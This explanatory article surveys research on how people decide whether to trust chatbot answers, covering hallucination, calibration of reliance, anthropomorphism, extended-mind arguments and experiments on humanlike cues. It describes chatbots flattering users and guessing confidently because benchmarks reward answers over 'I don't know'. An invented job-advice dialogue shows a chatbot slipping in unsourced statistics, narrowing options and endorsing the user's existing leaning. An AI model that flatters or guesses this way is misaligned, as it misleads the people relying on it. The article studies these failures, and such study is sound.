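# How people judge which chatbot answers to trust

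## What trusting a chatbot's answer involves

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about medicine, law, schoolwork, computer code and their own lives, and must decide whether to accept each reply, check it or set it aside. Long before chatbots existed, engineers and psychologists studied this kind of decision with autopilots and factory controllers. The decision is harder with chatbots because their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones, and because their manner resembles a person's, so users may judge them as they would judge a person. Chatbots are also useful for looking things up and thinking problems through, and people who avoid them altogether lose that help.

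### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot writes its replies with a language model, a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The model adds that piece and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions closely fit an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it, typically using people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and is helpful. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, fine-tuning also produces sycophancy as a side effect, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. The basic process doesn't retrieve verified facts, although many chatbots now have search tools.

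*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why this process produces fluent but false statements. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model reproduces them with few errors. A particular person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date never appears in the training text, the model can't predict it from the rest of the text, but it can still write a well-formed sentence with a plausible date. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough minimum for how often they occur. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear constantly in the training text, and models rarely get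 them wrong.

The proof uses a simpler task, which is to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. By the theorem, the share of falsehoods a model generates is at least about twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. (The exact bound subtracts two corrections, which are small when possible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities track the training text.) If a birthday appears nowhere in the text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so it sorts half the statements wrongly. Doubling that share means that nearly every date it generates is false. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors.

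Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to reply "I don't know", but it does so only partly. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests companies use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure outscores one that sometimes declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than the company's GPT-5-mini, but it got over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

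In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply looks like a fact on its own, so a reader would have reason to doubt it only after seeing that the others differ.

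Models differ widely in how often they make up an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were given 200 invented microbe names and told they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. About a third of the replies classified the nonexistent microbe anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. The best performer, GPT-5-nano, is a small model, so size alone does not explain the spread.

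### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Everyday speech uses "trust" both for what people feel about a source and for what they do with its answers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Any of these links can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A student close to a deadline may paste in a chatbot's answer despite thinking rather little of it. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot therefore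 doesn't establish whether they act on its answers.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With chatbots, appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers or using a chatbot for tasks it does badly. Underreliance means rejecting right answers that would have helped. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

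Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a human behavior, usually an unintentional one. It isn't necessarily foolish, because anyone who accepts answers from a source that is nearly always right will occasionally accept a wrong one.

Lee and See also distinguish between the calibration of trust and its resolution. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches a machine's ability on average. Experiments on chatbots usually test a version of it by comparing people's confidence in answers with how often the answers are right. Resolution is how finely trust rises and falls with the machine's ability. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, someone who has 80% confidence in every answer has excellent calibration but no resolution.

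### An example with a hundred questions

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Whenever the user rejects an answer, they work the question out alone and get it right half the time.

| Answers the user rejects | Correct among accepted answers | Correct among the user's own attempts | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 right, 2 wrong (one in ten, at random) | 72 | 5 | 77 |
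| 4 right, 4 wrong | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| 4 right, 12 wrong | 76 | 8 | 84 |

On average, the user loses half a point for each right answer rejected and gains half a point for each wrong one. The total is 80 plus half the difference between the number of wrong and right answers rejected, so rejecting answers helps only when more of them are wrong than right. A user who rejects four of each scores 80, the same as someone who accepts everything. That user has shown some discernment, since wrong answers make up half of the rejects but only a fifth of the whole set. Being more suspicious in general, without knowing which answers are likely to be wrong, lowers the score.

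Whether rejecting a chatbot's answers helps depends on how well the user can answer without it. Someone who would get only one question in five right alone must reject four wrong answers for every right one they reject to do as well as they would by accepting every answer. Someone who can look the answer up in a dependable source loses only time by doubting a right answer. So checking an answer is usually better than rejecting it on a hunch, at least when a check is available and worth the time.

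Unlike real use, the example has an answer key. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier experiments that measured reliance by having a person answer a question, see the machine's advice and then choose whether to revise the answer. Researchers count the revisions, or measure how far a numerical estimate moves toward the advice. Counting agreement alone wouldn't distinguish people who followed the machine from those who already agreed with it. This design fits chatbot conversations badly. Influence builds up over many turns, with no single moment of advice. A user may adopt a reply's wording but not its conclusion. Questions about a career or a marriage have no agreed correct answer to score against.

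Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, such as whether the user reached the goal. This mostly replaces one difficulty with another, because someone can take sound advice about a job and still be unlucky. They argue more broadly that overreliance should be measured regularly because its harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, may be well advanced before anyone notices. Critics point out that there is little evidence of widespread harm, and Ibrahim and colleagues reply that this is partly because good measures are lacking. Their reply is fair, but the missing evidence is just as compatible with the problem being small.

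### How reliable chatbots are now

The best current models answer easy questions correctly almost every time, but they still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that a person can solve without special knowledge, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required a model to answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

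If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would answer correctly on all sixteen tries only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that errors are concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Asking the same question twice may expose an inconsistent answer, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats each time.

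These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, and they gave the models no search or other tools. Human testers working without aids got 91% of the original questions (one per family) right, which was below the best models' single-try scores. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and the order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of that for people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The invented example assumed that a user's own attempts succeed equally often on every kind of question. In practice, overruling a chatbot will probably help a user who is counting the keys on a ring in a picture but hurt one who is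 working through a chain of deductions.

The wording of the wrong answers usually gave readers no hint that they might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to read the failed responses, and it found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in about a fifth of them. The share was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The judge did not label the correct responses, so these results don't show whether hedged answers from any of these models are more likely to be wrong.

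Error rates also depend heavily on the task. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that 38 models solved an average of 59% of a set of graduate economics problems, and that the strongest solved 83%. The problems ranged from ones that almost every model solved to ones that almost none did. A user who sees a chatbot answer one kind of question correctly learns rather little about how well it will answer another kind.

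Both of these tests use questions with known answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks where success is easy to verify and how it performs on open-ended ones. They mainly have AI research in mind. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. It is plausible, but a guess, that the same gap exists when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job. If it does, test scores are least helpful for the questions that users find hardest to check.

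Ibrahim and colleagues think the problem will grow as models improve, because a more capable system's errors are more convincing and so harder to spot. The arithmetic supports part of their view. A chatbot that gets 97 of 100 questions right leaves three errors to find, and the user from the earlier example who rejects one answer in ten at random would drop from 97 to about 92. Fewer wrong answers get through overall, which is good, but the skill of picking them out becomes rarer and is worth less per question, except where a single error has serious consequences.

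### Why a program can seem like a person

A user who cannot tell from the content whether an answer is right may judge it by the manner of the reply. Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as understanding, feeling or intention to things that are not human, can then influence that judgment. Even a simple program can trigger it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by matching typed sentences against stored patterns and rearranging the words into a response. A rule could turn "you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Many early users reportedly credited the program with intelligence and understanding, even after hearing its limits explained, and people still call this tendency the ELIZA effect. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum argued that people should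 never let computers make important decisions, because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

ELIZA had no knowledge to offer, so anyone who credited it with understanding was mistaken. The case is less clear with today's chatbots, because they are often right and users have some reason to be impressed.

Lee and See summarize work from the 1990s by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which found that people respond socially to technology and that their reactions to computers can resemble their reactions to human collaborators. Later research by Nass and a colleague found that even small differences in phrasing matter. Software that used the phrase "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to people with dominant personalities, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive people, though the advice could be identical.

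Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (how reliably it does the job), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Among people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, and a warm manner is common but fallible evidence of it. A chatbot's warm manner comes from its training. A user who takes it as a sign of good intentions has still learned nothing about performance, which determines whether a date in the reply is correct.

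## Arguments for and against thinking with a chatbot

People choosing a career, drafting a difficult letter or looking for a flaw in an argument want help with thinking more than they want facts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a chatbot can give that help. Defenders argue that people have always done part of their thinking with things outside their heads, such as notebooks. Critics reply that a chatbot, unlike a notebook, can give flattering or made-up answers.

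### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mental process can run partly outside the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, compared with about 300 on the screen, including the time to find the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit before they decide where to put it. Clark and Chalmers argue that this rotation should count as thinking because it would if it happened inside the brain.

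Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim to beliefs. Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. Four features make the case convincing: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically accepts what he reads there, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the last of these.

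A chatbot on a phone is easy to consult, and some people now make few decisions without one. The problem is accepting its answers automatically. Otto can reasonably do this with his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, whereas a chatbot's user has never seen most of what it will produce. Accepting its answers automatically comes close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. But Clark and Chalmers's test requires automatic acceptance, so the more carefully a person checks a chatbot's answers, the less those answers count as part of that person's mind. Information can also be part of a mind and still be false. Clark and Chalmers imagine a second Otto who once wrote down the wrong street, so he believes the museum is on 51st Street and goes there. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail their test unless a user was unusually skilled with computers, reliant on them and trusting,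 but such users no longer seem so unusual.

Tetris is a better model for careful use of a chatbot than the notebook, because the player turns the shape, looks at it and then decides. Clark and Chalmers also mention Scrabble players who shuffle their tiles to prompt a word, and a philosopher who develops her ideas by writing. Unlike the tiles, though, a chatbot writes sentences. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for this kind of hybrid work, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking extended by outside resources. A writer who accepts a suggested ending to a half-formed sentence may not be able to tell afterwards whether they had meant it.

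Clark applied the theory to chatbots and similar systems in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He recalls Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory, and answers that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. One of his examples is the board game Go, where human players started to make more novel moves after programs began to beat the best of them. He wants people to learn when to trust which tool, a discipline he calls extended cognitive hygiene, rather than accept everything a machine produces. His defence therefore depends on a skill that many users may lack. Go is also a favourable case, because players learn within hours whether they won. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move abroad may wait years and never learn how the alternative would have gone.

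### Chatbots as thought partners

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues want AI to be more active than a notebook. They define a thought partner as a person or AI that works with someone to advance some part of their thinking, such as making a plan, debating a question or making sense of data. A good thought partner must understand the user, including the user's false beliefs and limited time. The user must also be able to understand it, and both must work from an accurate, shared picture of the world.

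The program WatChat illustrates why understanding the user matters. When a programmer asks why some code gave a surprising result, WatChat infers which misconception would have led them to expect something else, then explains the result in a way that addresses that misconception. A correct answer that ignored the misconception might help the programmer fix this piece of code but leave them to make the same mistake again.

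"Thought partner" is thus a standard to meet, and Collins and colleagues thought the language models of 2024 fell short of it. They believed that those models produced humanlike text without reasoning robustly about the world or other minds, and that developers should build systems with explicit models of the user and the task. Language models have since improved a great deal, largely through other methods. Even a very capable chatbot still has difficulty understanding the user, though, because it may have very little information, such as three sentences about a marriage.

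Collins and colleagues also distinguish "human-centric" systems, which suit the way people think, from "human-like" ones, which present themselves as people. They want systems that are human-centric but not human-like. They note that the label "teammate" can mislead because it suggests that the machine and the person are equals. They worry about overreliance and the loss of critical thinking, but also that some people benefit too little from these systems because nobody has taught them how to use the technology.

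### Questions from an unreliable source

Another defence applies even when the chatbot is unreliable. A user who takes a fact from a chatbot needs it to be right, but a user who takes a question or an objection can think it through and act on it only if it seems sound. "What would you regret in five years?" is as good a question from a stranger as from a friend. In 1975 the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt published *Oblique Strategies*, a deck of terse suggestions that artists draw at random when they are stuck. People find the cards useful even though they contain no information about the artist's work. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes a similar benefit for students, who may reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption after reading a chatbot's reply.

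This is the argument from reflective use, and it works as long as the user supplies the judgement. The quality of the source still matters, because considering objections takes time, and a source whose objections are mostly beside the point isn't worth that time.

A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot selects which reasons to mention. Suppose there are four good reasons to take a job and four equally good reasons to refuse it, and a chatbot brings up all four reasons to take it but only one to refuse. All five reasons are true, and the user weighs each correctly, but still sees four reasons against one when the two sides are actually equal. To notice the problem, the user would have to think of the three missing reasons, and a person who can do that unaided needed less help to begin with.

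### Mirrors, indifference and pretended empathy

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors. A language model reproduces patterns of human thought without thinking, much as a mirror shows a face without having one. Those patterns come from records of the past, in which some people's words are overrepresented. Vallor fears that people who ask AI what to do next will get back the ideas and prejudices of the past, and will lose practice in deciding what they want to become.

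The mirror metaphor fits some uses better than others. The past that a chatbot reflects is mostly other people's, so a student whose parents never negotiated a salary can learn from it what classmates learned at home. The chatbot reflects the user when it agrees with whatever the user says, a tendency that researchers have since measured. Vallor's worry about the shared past also has some support. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which language models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers. The models produced agreement in areas where the philosophers are sharply divided. Someone who asks such a model for objections may get the standard ones and miss an unusual one that matters.

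Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that language models produce text that looks right, with no concern for whether it is. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. They call the models' output "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, so whether a chatbot can produce it depends on whether it has intentions. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something went wrong with the model's perception, when on their account the model does the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

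Hicks and colleagues' charge of indifference to truth is a fair description of pretraining, and it agrees with Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models invent birthdays. But a system can be indifferent to truth and still be accurate. People trust a thermometer because its maker tied the reading to the heat of the room. Developers tie a chatbot's output to the facts, though less tightly, when they train it on problems with known answers and connect it to a search engine. The best models' high scores on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions would be hard to explain otherwise. The charge has more force where no answer key exists, as with career advice. It has little force against reflective use, since the deck of cards is also indifferent to truth, although the deck doesn't mix in statistics as a chatbot can.

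Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more to the relationships people form with chatbots than to the information chatbots give. Her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, is about people who turn to chatbots as friends, lovers and therapists. In an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, she calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots". She argues that there is no "I" behind the word, so the connection is a deceit, and nobody cares what the user does after the conversation ends. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports her concern about "pretend empathy", along with interviews in which parents described children convinced that a person was inside the phone. Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that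 users come to judge other people by what a chatbot can deliver, a comparison in which a friend who is tired or disagrees will do badly.

Interviews like these can't establish how common such effects are. A source that doesn't care about its users may still be accurate, as a railway timetable is, but care is relevant to trust. A friend who advises against a job will probably hear how things turned out and may be blamed, so the friend has a reason to think hard and to risk giving offence. A chatbot has no such stake, however warm its manner. This part of Turkle's argument should worry even people who see nothing wrong with enjoying a chatbot's company.

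### A conversation about a job

It can be hard to keep questions apart from facts, as this invented conversation shows. Dana, an accountant, tells a chatbot that she is bored at work, that a start-up has offered her a better salary and that she is inclined to accept. Over the next few minutes, the chatbot writes the lines below.

| The chatbot's line | How Dana can judge it |
|---|---|
| "What would have to change for you to want to stay?" | Alone |
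| "You've mentioned boredom three times and the salary once." | Alone, by scrolling up and counting |
| "So this is a choice between security and growth." | Alone, if she notices that it leaves options out |
| "Most people who accept a counter-offer leave within a year anyway." | Outside check: is there a study behind this? |
| "Since most start-ups fail within three years, how would you cope with losing the job?" | The question alone; the figure needs an outside check |
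| "You can probably leave with a month's notice." | Outside check: her contract |
| "You clearly know what you want, and I'd trust that." | Outside check: a friend, or a new conversation in which she leans towards staying |

The remark about security and growth is easy to accept because it contains no figure and no obvious error. But it leaves out several options, such as Dana asking her employer for different work or looking for a third job that is both safe and interesting. If she accepts this framing, she may weigh the two remaining options carefully and still miss the best one. If she also believes the claim about counter-offers, she has a reason not to negotiate with her employer, which is one of the options the remark left out.

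The line about start-ups is awkward in another way. It is phrased as a question, and imagining the loss of the job is a sensible exercise that needs no expertise. But to answer it, Dana has to go along with the figure at the start of the sentence, and she is unlikely to ask where the figure came from while she is picturing herself unemployed.

Dana had already told the chatbot which way she was leaning when it encouraged her at the end. If it would have encouraged her equally had she leaned towards staying, its encouragement is no evidence about the job. She can find out in a minute by opening a new conversation and saying she leans the other way, though few people in her position would think to do it.

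Dana therefore can't choose reflective use at the start and then forget about it, because lines she can judge alone appear in the same paragraph, and in the same friendly tone, as lines she can't. The argument from reflective use applies to the questions, but not to any premises they contain.

### Is there anyone there?

Dana might also feel that the encouragement came from someone who had taken an interest in her. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on what it means to treat a thing as someone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, the design stance uses what the thing's makers built it to do, and the intentional stance treats it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program does better to assume that it wants to win and has seen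 the threat to its queen than to study its circuits. Dennett thought this success at prediction was enough to justify the intentional stance.

By this standard, "it wants to please me" is a good thing to think about a chatbot, because it helps users predict flattery. The intentional stance works less well for the three different birthdays that a chatbot gave Adam Kalai, since a person who knew the date would have repeated it and an honest person who didn't would have said so. The design stance, which treats the chatbot as a program that continues text plausibly, does predict such inconsistent answers. Users need both stances and the skill to switch between them. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, Dennett called machines that pose as people "counterfeit people" and wanted severe legal penalties for those who create them.

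In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part, usually that of a helpful assistant. Users can then describe the character in everyday terms, such as patient or sorry, without ascribing patience or sorrow to the program. They add that the program doesn't commit itself to one character with a fixed history, and illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have an object in mind. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the player has it generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, whereas a human player would have had one object in mind from the start. (Many current systems write private notes before they reply and could record an object there, so the game might now go differently.)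 The account doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answers are reliable, since an actor playing a doctor will give sound medical advice if the script is sound.

In May 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Dawkins named his instance of it Claudia and gave it the text of a novel he was writing. He found its response so subtle that he told the chatbot it was conscious, whether it knew it or not. According to ThePrint, his own title for the piece was a question about what on earth consciousness is for if Claudia doesn't have it. The question is a natural one for a biologist, because if a machine can do what people do without being conscious, it is hard to see why evolution would have produced consciousness.

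In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, the science writer James Gleick thinks that Dawkins fell for the ELIZA effect. Dawkins had asked what it is like to be Claude, which Gleick calls a leading question. It echoes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, and the chatbot responded to the allusion, as one would expect, since its training text no doubt included the paper. Dawkins didn't publish what the chatbot had written about his novel, but Gleick plausibly guesses that it was lavish praise.

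Other critics attacked the inference itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Dawkins, said that Dawkins's own observation that a new "self" begins with every conversation undermined his conclusion. The neuroscientist Anil Seth had argued months earlier, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation.

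By November, when asked whether he still believed Claude was conscious, Dawkins told Hoskin in *Dawkins's leap of faith*, "I don't know." But he still challenged sceptics who think a future machine could be conscious to say what it could do to convince them that Claude isn't already doing. That is a good question for anyone who judges consciousness by behaviour. Seth has an answer, because he thinks what a system is made of may matter more than what it does. If text prediction is enough to account for Claude's words, as in Gleick's explanation, then they aren't evidence that Claude is conscious, but that doesn't show that it isn't.

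Knowing whether Claude is conscious wouldn't tell Dawkins whether it had judged his novel well. Conscious people often misjudge manuscripts, and a calculator gets sums right without feeling anything. Dawkins's politeness toward Claude matters more here than his views on its consciousness. In passages that Gleick quotes, Dawkins describes a "human discomfort" about trying the chatbot's patience with too many questions, and he keeps his doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings. Users discover weak answers by asking repeated questions and voicing their doubts. A person who holds these back out of courtesy checks less and is more likely to accept a weak answer, whether or not Claude has feelings.

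### Several voices instead of one

Ghosh and colleagues accept much of the case against chatbots but blame a design decision that companies could reverse, which is to present a finished answer in a single authoritative voice. They argue that users have nothing to compare the answer with, so they stop comparing. Users also get one political slant and one set of cultural assumptions, without any sign that others exist. Ghosh and colleagues grant that narrow training data and narrow groups of human raters contribute to this, but they claim that the single voice allows the harm to reach the user.

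They propose showing the user several characters at once. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond side by side, and the user can change how many there are and how much they differ. The idea draws on multiplayer games, in which each role gives a player a partial view and permission to disagree. Dana's Optimist might talk about growth while her Skeptic asked to see the start-up's accounts. The plan meets two of the main objections to reflective use, because no single way of framing her choice would go unopposed and the characters couldn't all agree with her.

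Using several characters does less to address false statements. The characters typically run on the same underlying model, so the Fact Checker has the same knowledge gaps as the character it is checking. If they all repeat an error, their agreement will look like confirmation. Ghosh and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and they warn that a one-sided cast could increase the pressure to conform. Turkle would probably not consider four programs that use the word "I" an improvement on one, either.

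The number of voices may also not be what matters. Some of the most encouraging evidence that Ghosh and colleagues review comes from Socratic chatbots, which ask students probing questions instead of giving answers. In a test with 94 university students, those who used one got higher marks for their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these chatbots have a single voice. Getting a finished answer may therefore do more harm than hearing only one voice. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by changing how one voice replies. Ghosh and colleagues call for direct comparisons between the two designs, over months of use and with varied groups of people, because researchers have so far tested plural systems mostly with automated scores and expert ratings.

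## Experiments on humanlike style and trust

Critics such as Turkle object to chatbots that say "I" and pretend to care, and the ELIZA effect suggests that even slight humanlike touches impress people. To test whether such touches also make people believe a chatbot's answers, researchers randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ in a humanlike cue, such as a voice, a name or a warm tone. Each group then has similar proportions of trusting and suspicious people, so if one group believes its chatbot more, the cue is the likely reason. These experiments have produced conflicting results since 2024. A humanlike style made answers more believable in some and made no difference in others, and in one the plainest version of the chatbot was the most persuasive.

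### A voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) varied two cues in an experiment with 2,165 American adults. About half only read the chatbot's answers, while the rest also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. Each answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Participants clicked a button to ask twenty fixed questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and all received the same prewritten answers. After each answer, they rated how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and how human the system seemed.

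The voice made the system seem more human and its answers seem slightly more accurate. On the usual reading of the published figures, it raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about a fifth. People found answers about careers the most believable and answers about medication the least, and the gap between them was over three times as large as the effect of the voice. The voice didn't change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or how ready they said they were to check its answers.

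The word "I" didn't make the system seem more human or change its average accuracy rating across all topics. Answers about medication were rated slightly more accurate with "I", and answers about careers slightly less. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" may make a detailed answer about a drug sound like it comes from an expert, but make an answer about a career sound like an opinion.

These small differences may not be real. The published margins of error for the accuracy ratings are far smaller than those for the same people's risk ratings, and smaller than is normal for a sample of this size. If they were as wide as the risk margins, the effect of the voice would still be statistically significant, but the career result would be borderline. The risk ratings followed a matching pattern, which gives the differences some support, though it is hard to see why a pronoun would change how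 bad a wrong answer about a medicine would be. Participants may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase repeated twenty times. The pronoun could matter more where it introduces an admission of doubt, as in "I'm not sure, but".

A follow-up by Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, used the same two cues to compare four generations of American adults (1,530 people). Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, found the system less humanlike than the older generations did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. The voice raised accuracy ratings with no sign of a difference between generations, so young users may start out more sceptical but still respond to a voice. The generations also differed in what they would check, with Baby Boomers more likely to check answers about medication and health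 disorders, and Generation Z more likely to check answers about cooking. The participants may overlap with those in the 2024 study, so the voice result isn't necessarily an independent confirmation.

Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones, so the voice may have raised accuracy ratings either by making people more gullible or by removing unfounded doubts. Participants also had nothing to lose by believing the chatbot, so giving a high rating carried no risk.

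### Trusting a chatbot with money

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run at Google with 3,500 participants from ten countries. In the preliminary one, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, about everyday subjects such as food. Given a list of traits to rate, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They talked about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Evidently, people can give a chatbot a high rating for a trait they didn't have in mind.

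The main experiment used the kinds of cues people had mentioned. It involved 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Some versions of the chatbot had a humanlike presentation, with a name such as Alex, a human emoji, slang, and replies that varied in speed and length. Some had humanlike manners, with warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. The most humanlike version had both, and the plainest had neither. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

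Afterwards, each participant played a trust game with the chatbot. The player starts with 100 points, worth real money, and decides how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers triple the points sent, and the chatbot decides how many to return. For example, a player who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. The player finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns 90, but only 40 if it returns nothing. The researchers measured trust by the number of points the player sent.

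People rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points more human than the plainest one on a five-point scale, but they didn't entrust more money to it. The average amounts sent differed by 0.2% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary (d = 0.002). Researchers conventionally call an effect of d = 0.2 small, and a further test showed that the true difference was very unlikely to be even that large. This is evidence that the humanlike cues had little or no effect on the money sent. The same cues did change how people talked. Users of the most humanlike version sent more messages (d = 0.25), and both they and the chatbot wrote at greater length, although nobody had instructed the chatbot to.

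The trust game measures whether people expect the chatbot to hand money back, which has more to do with its intentions than its knowledge, so it isn't an ideal test of whether they believe what it tells them. The rules also listed the AI's goal as maximizing its own points, and a player who took that literally would send nothing, however friendly the chatbot had been. But the researchers also asked people directly whether they trusted the chatbot and thought its information was correct, and found no significant overall increase in self-reported trust either. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence didn't rise. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust didn't increase because people found the chatbot more human but no more capable.

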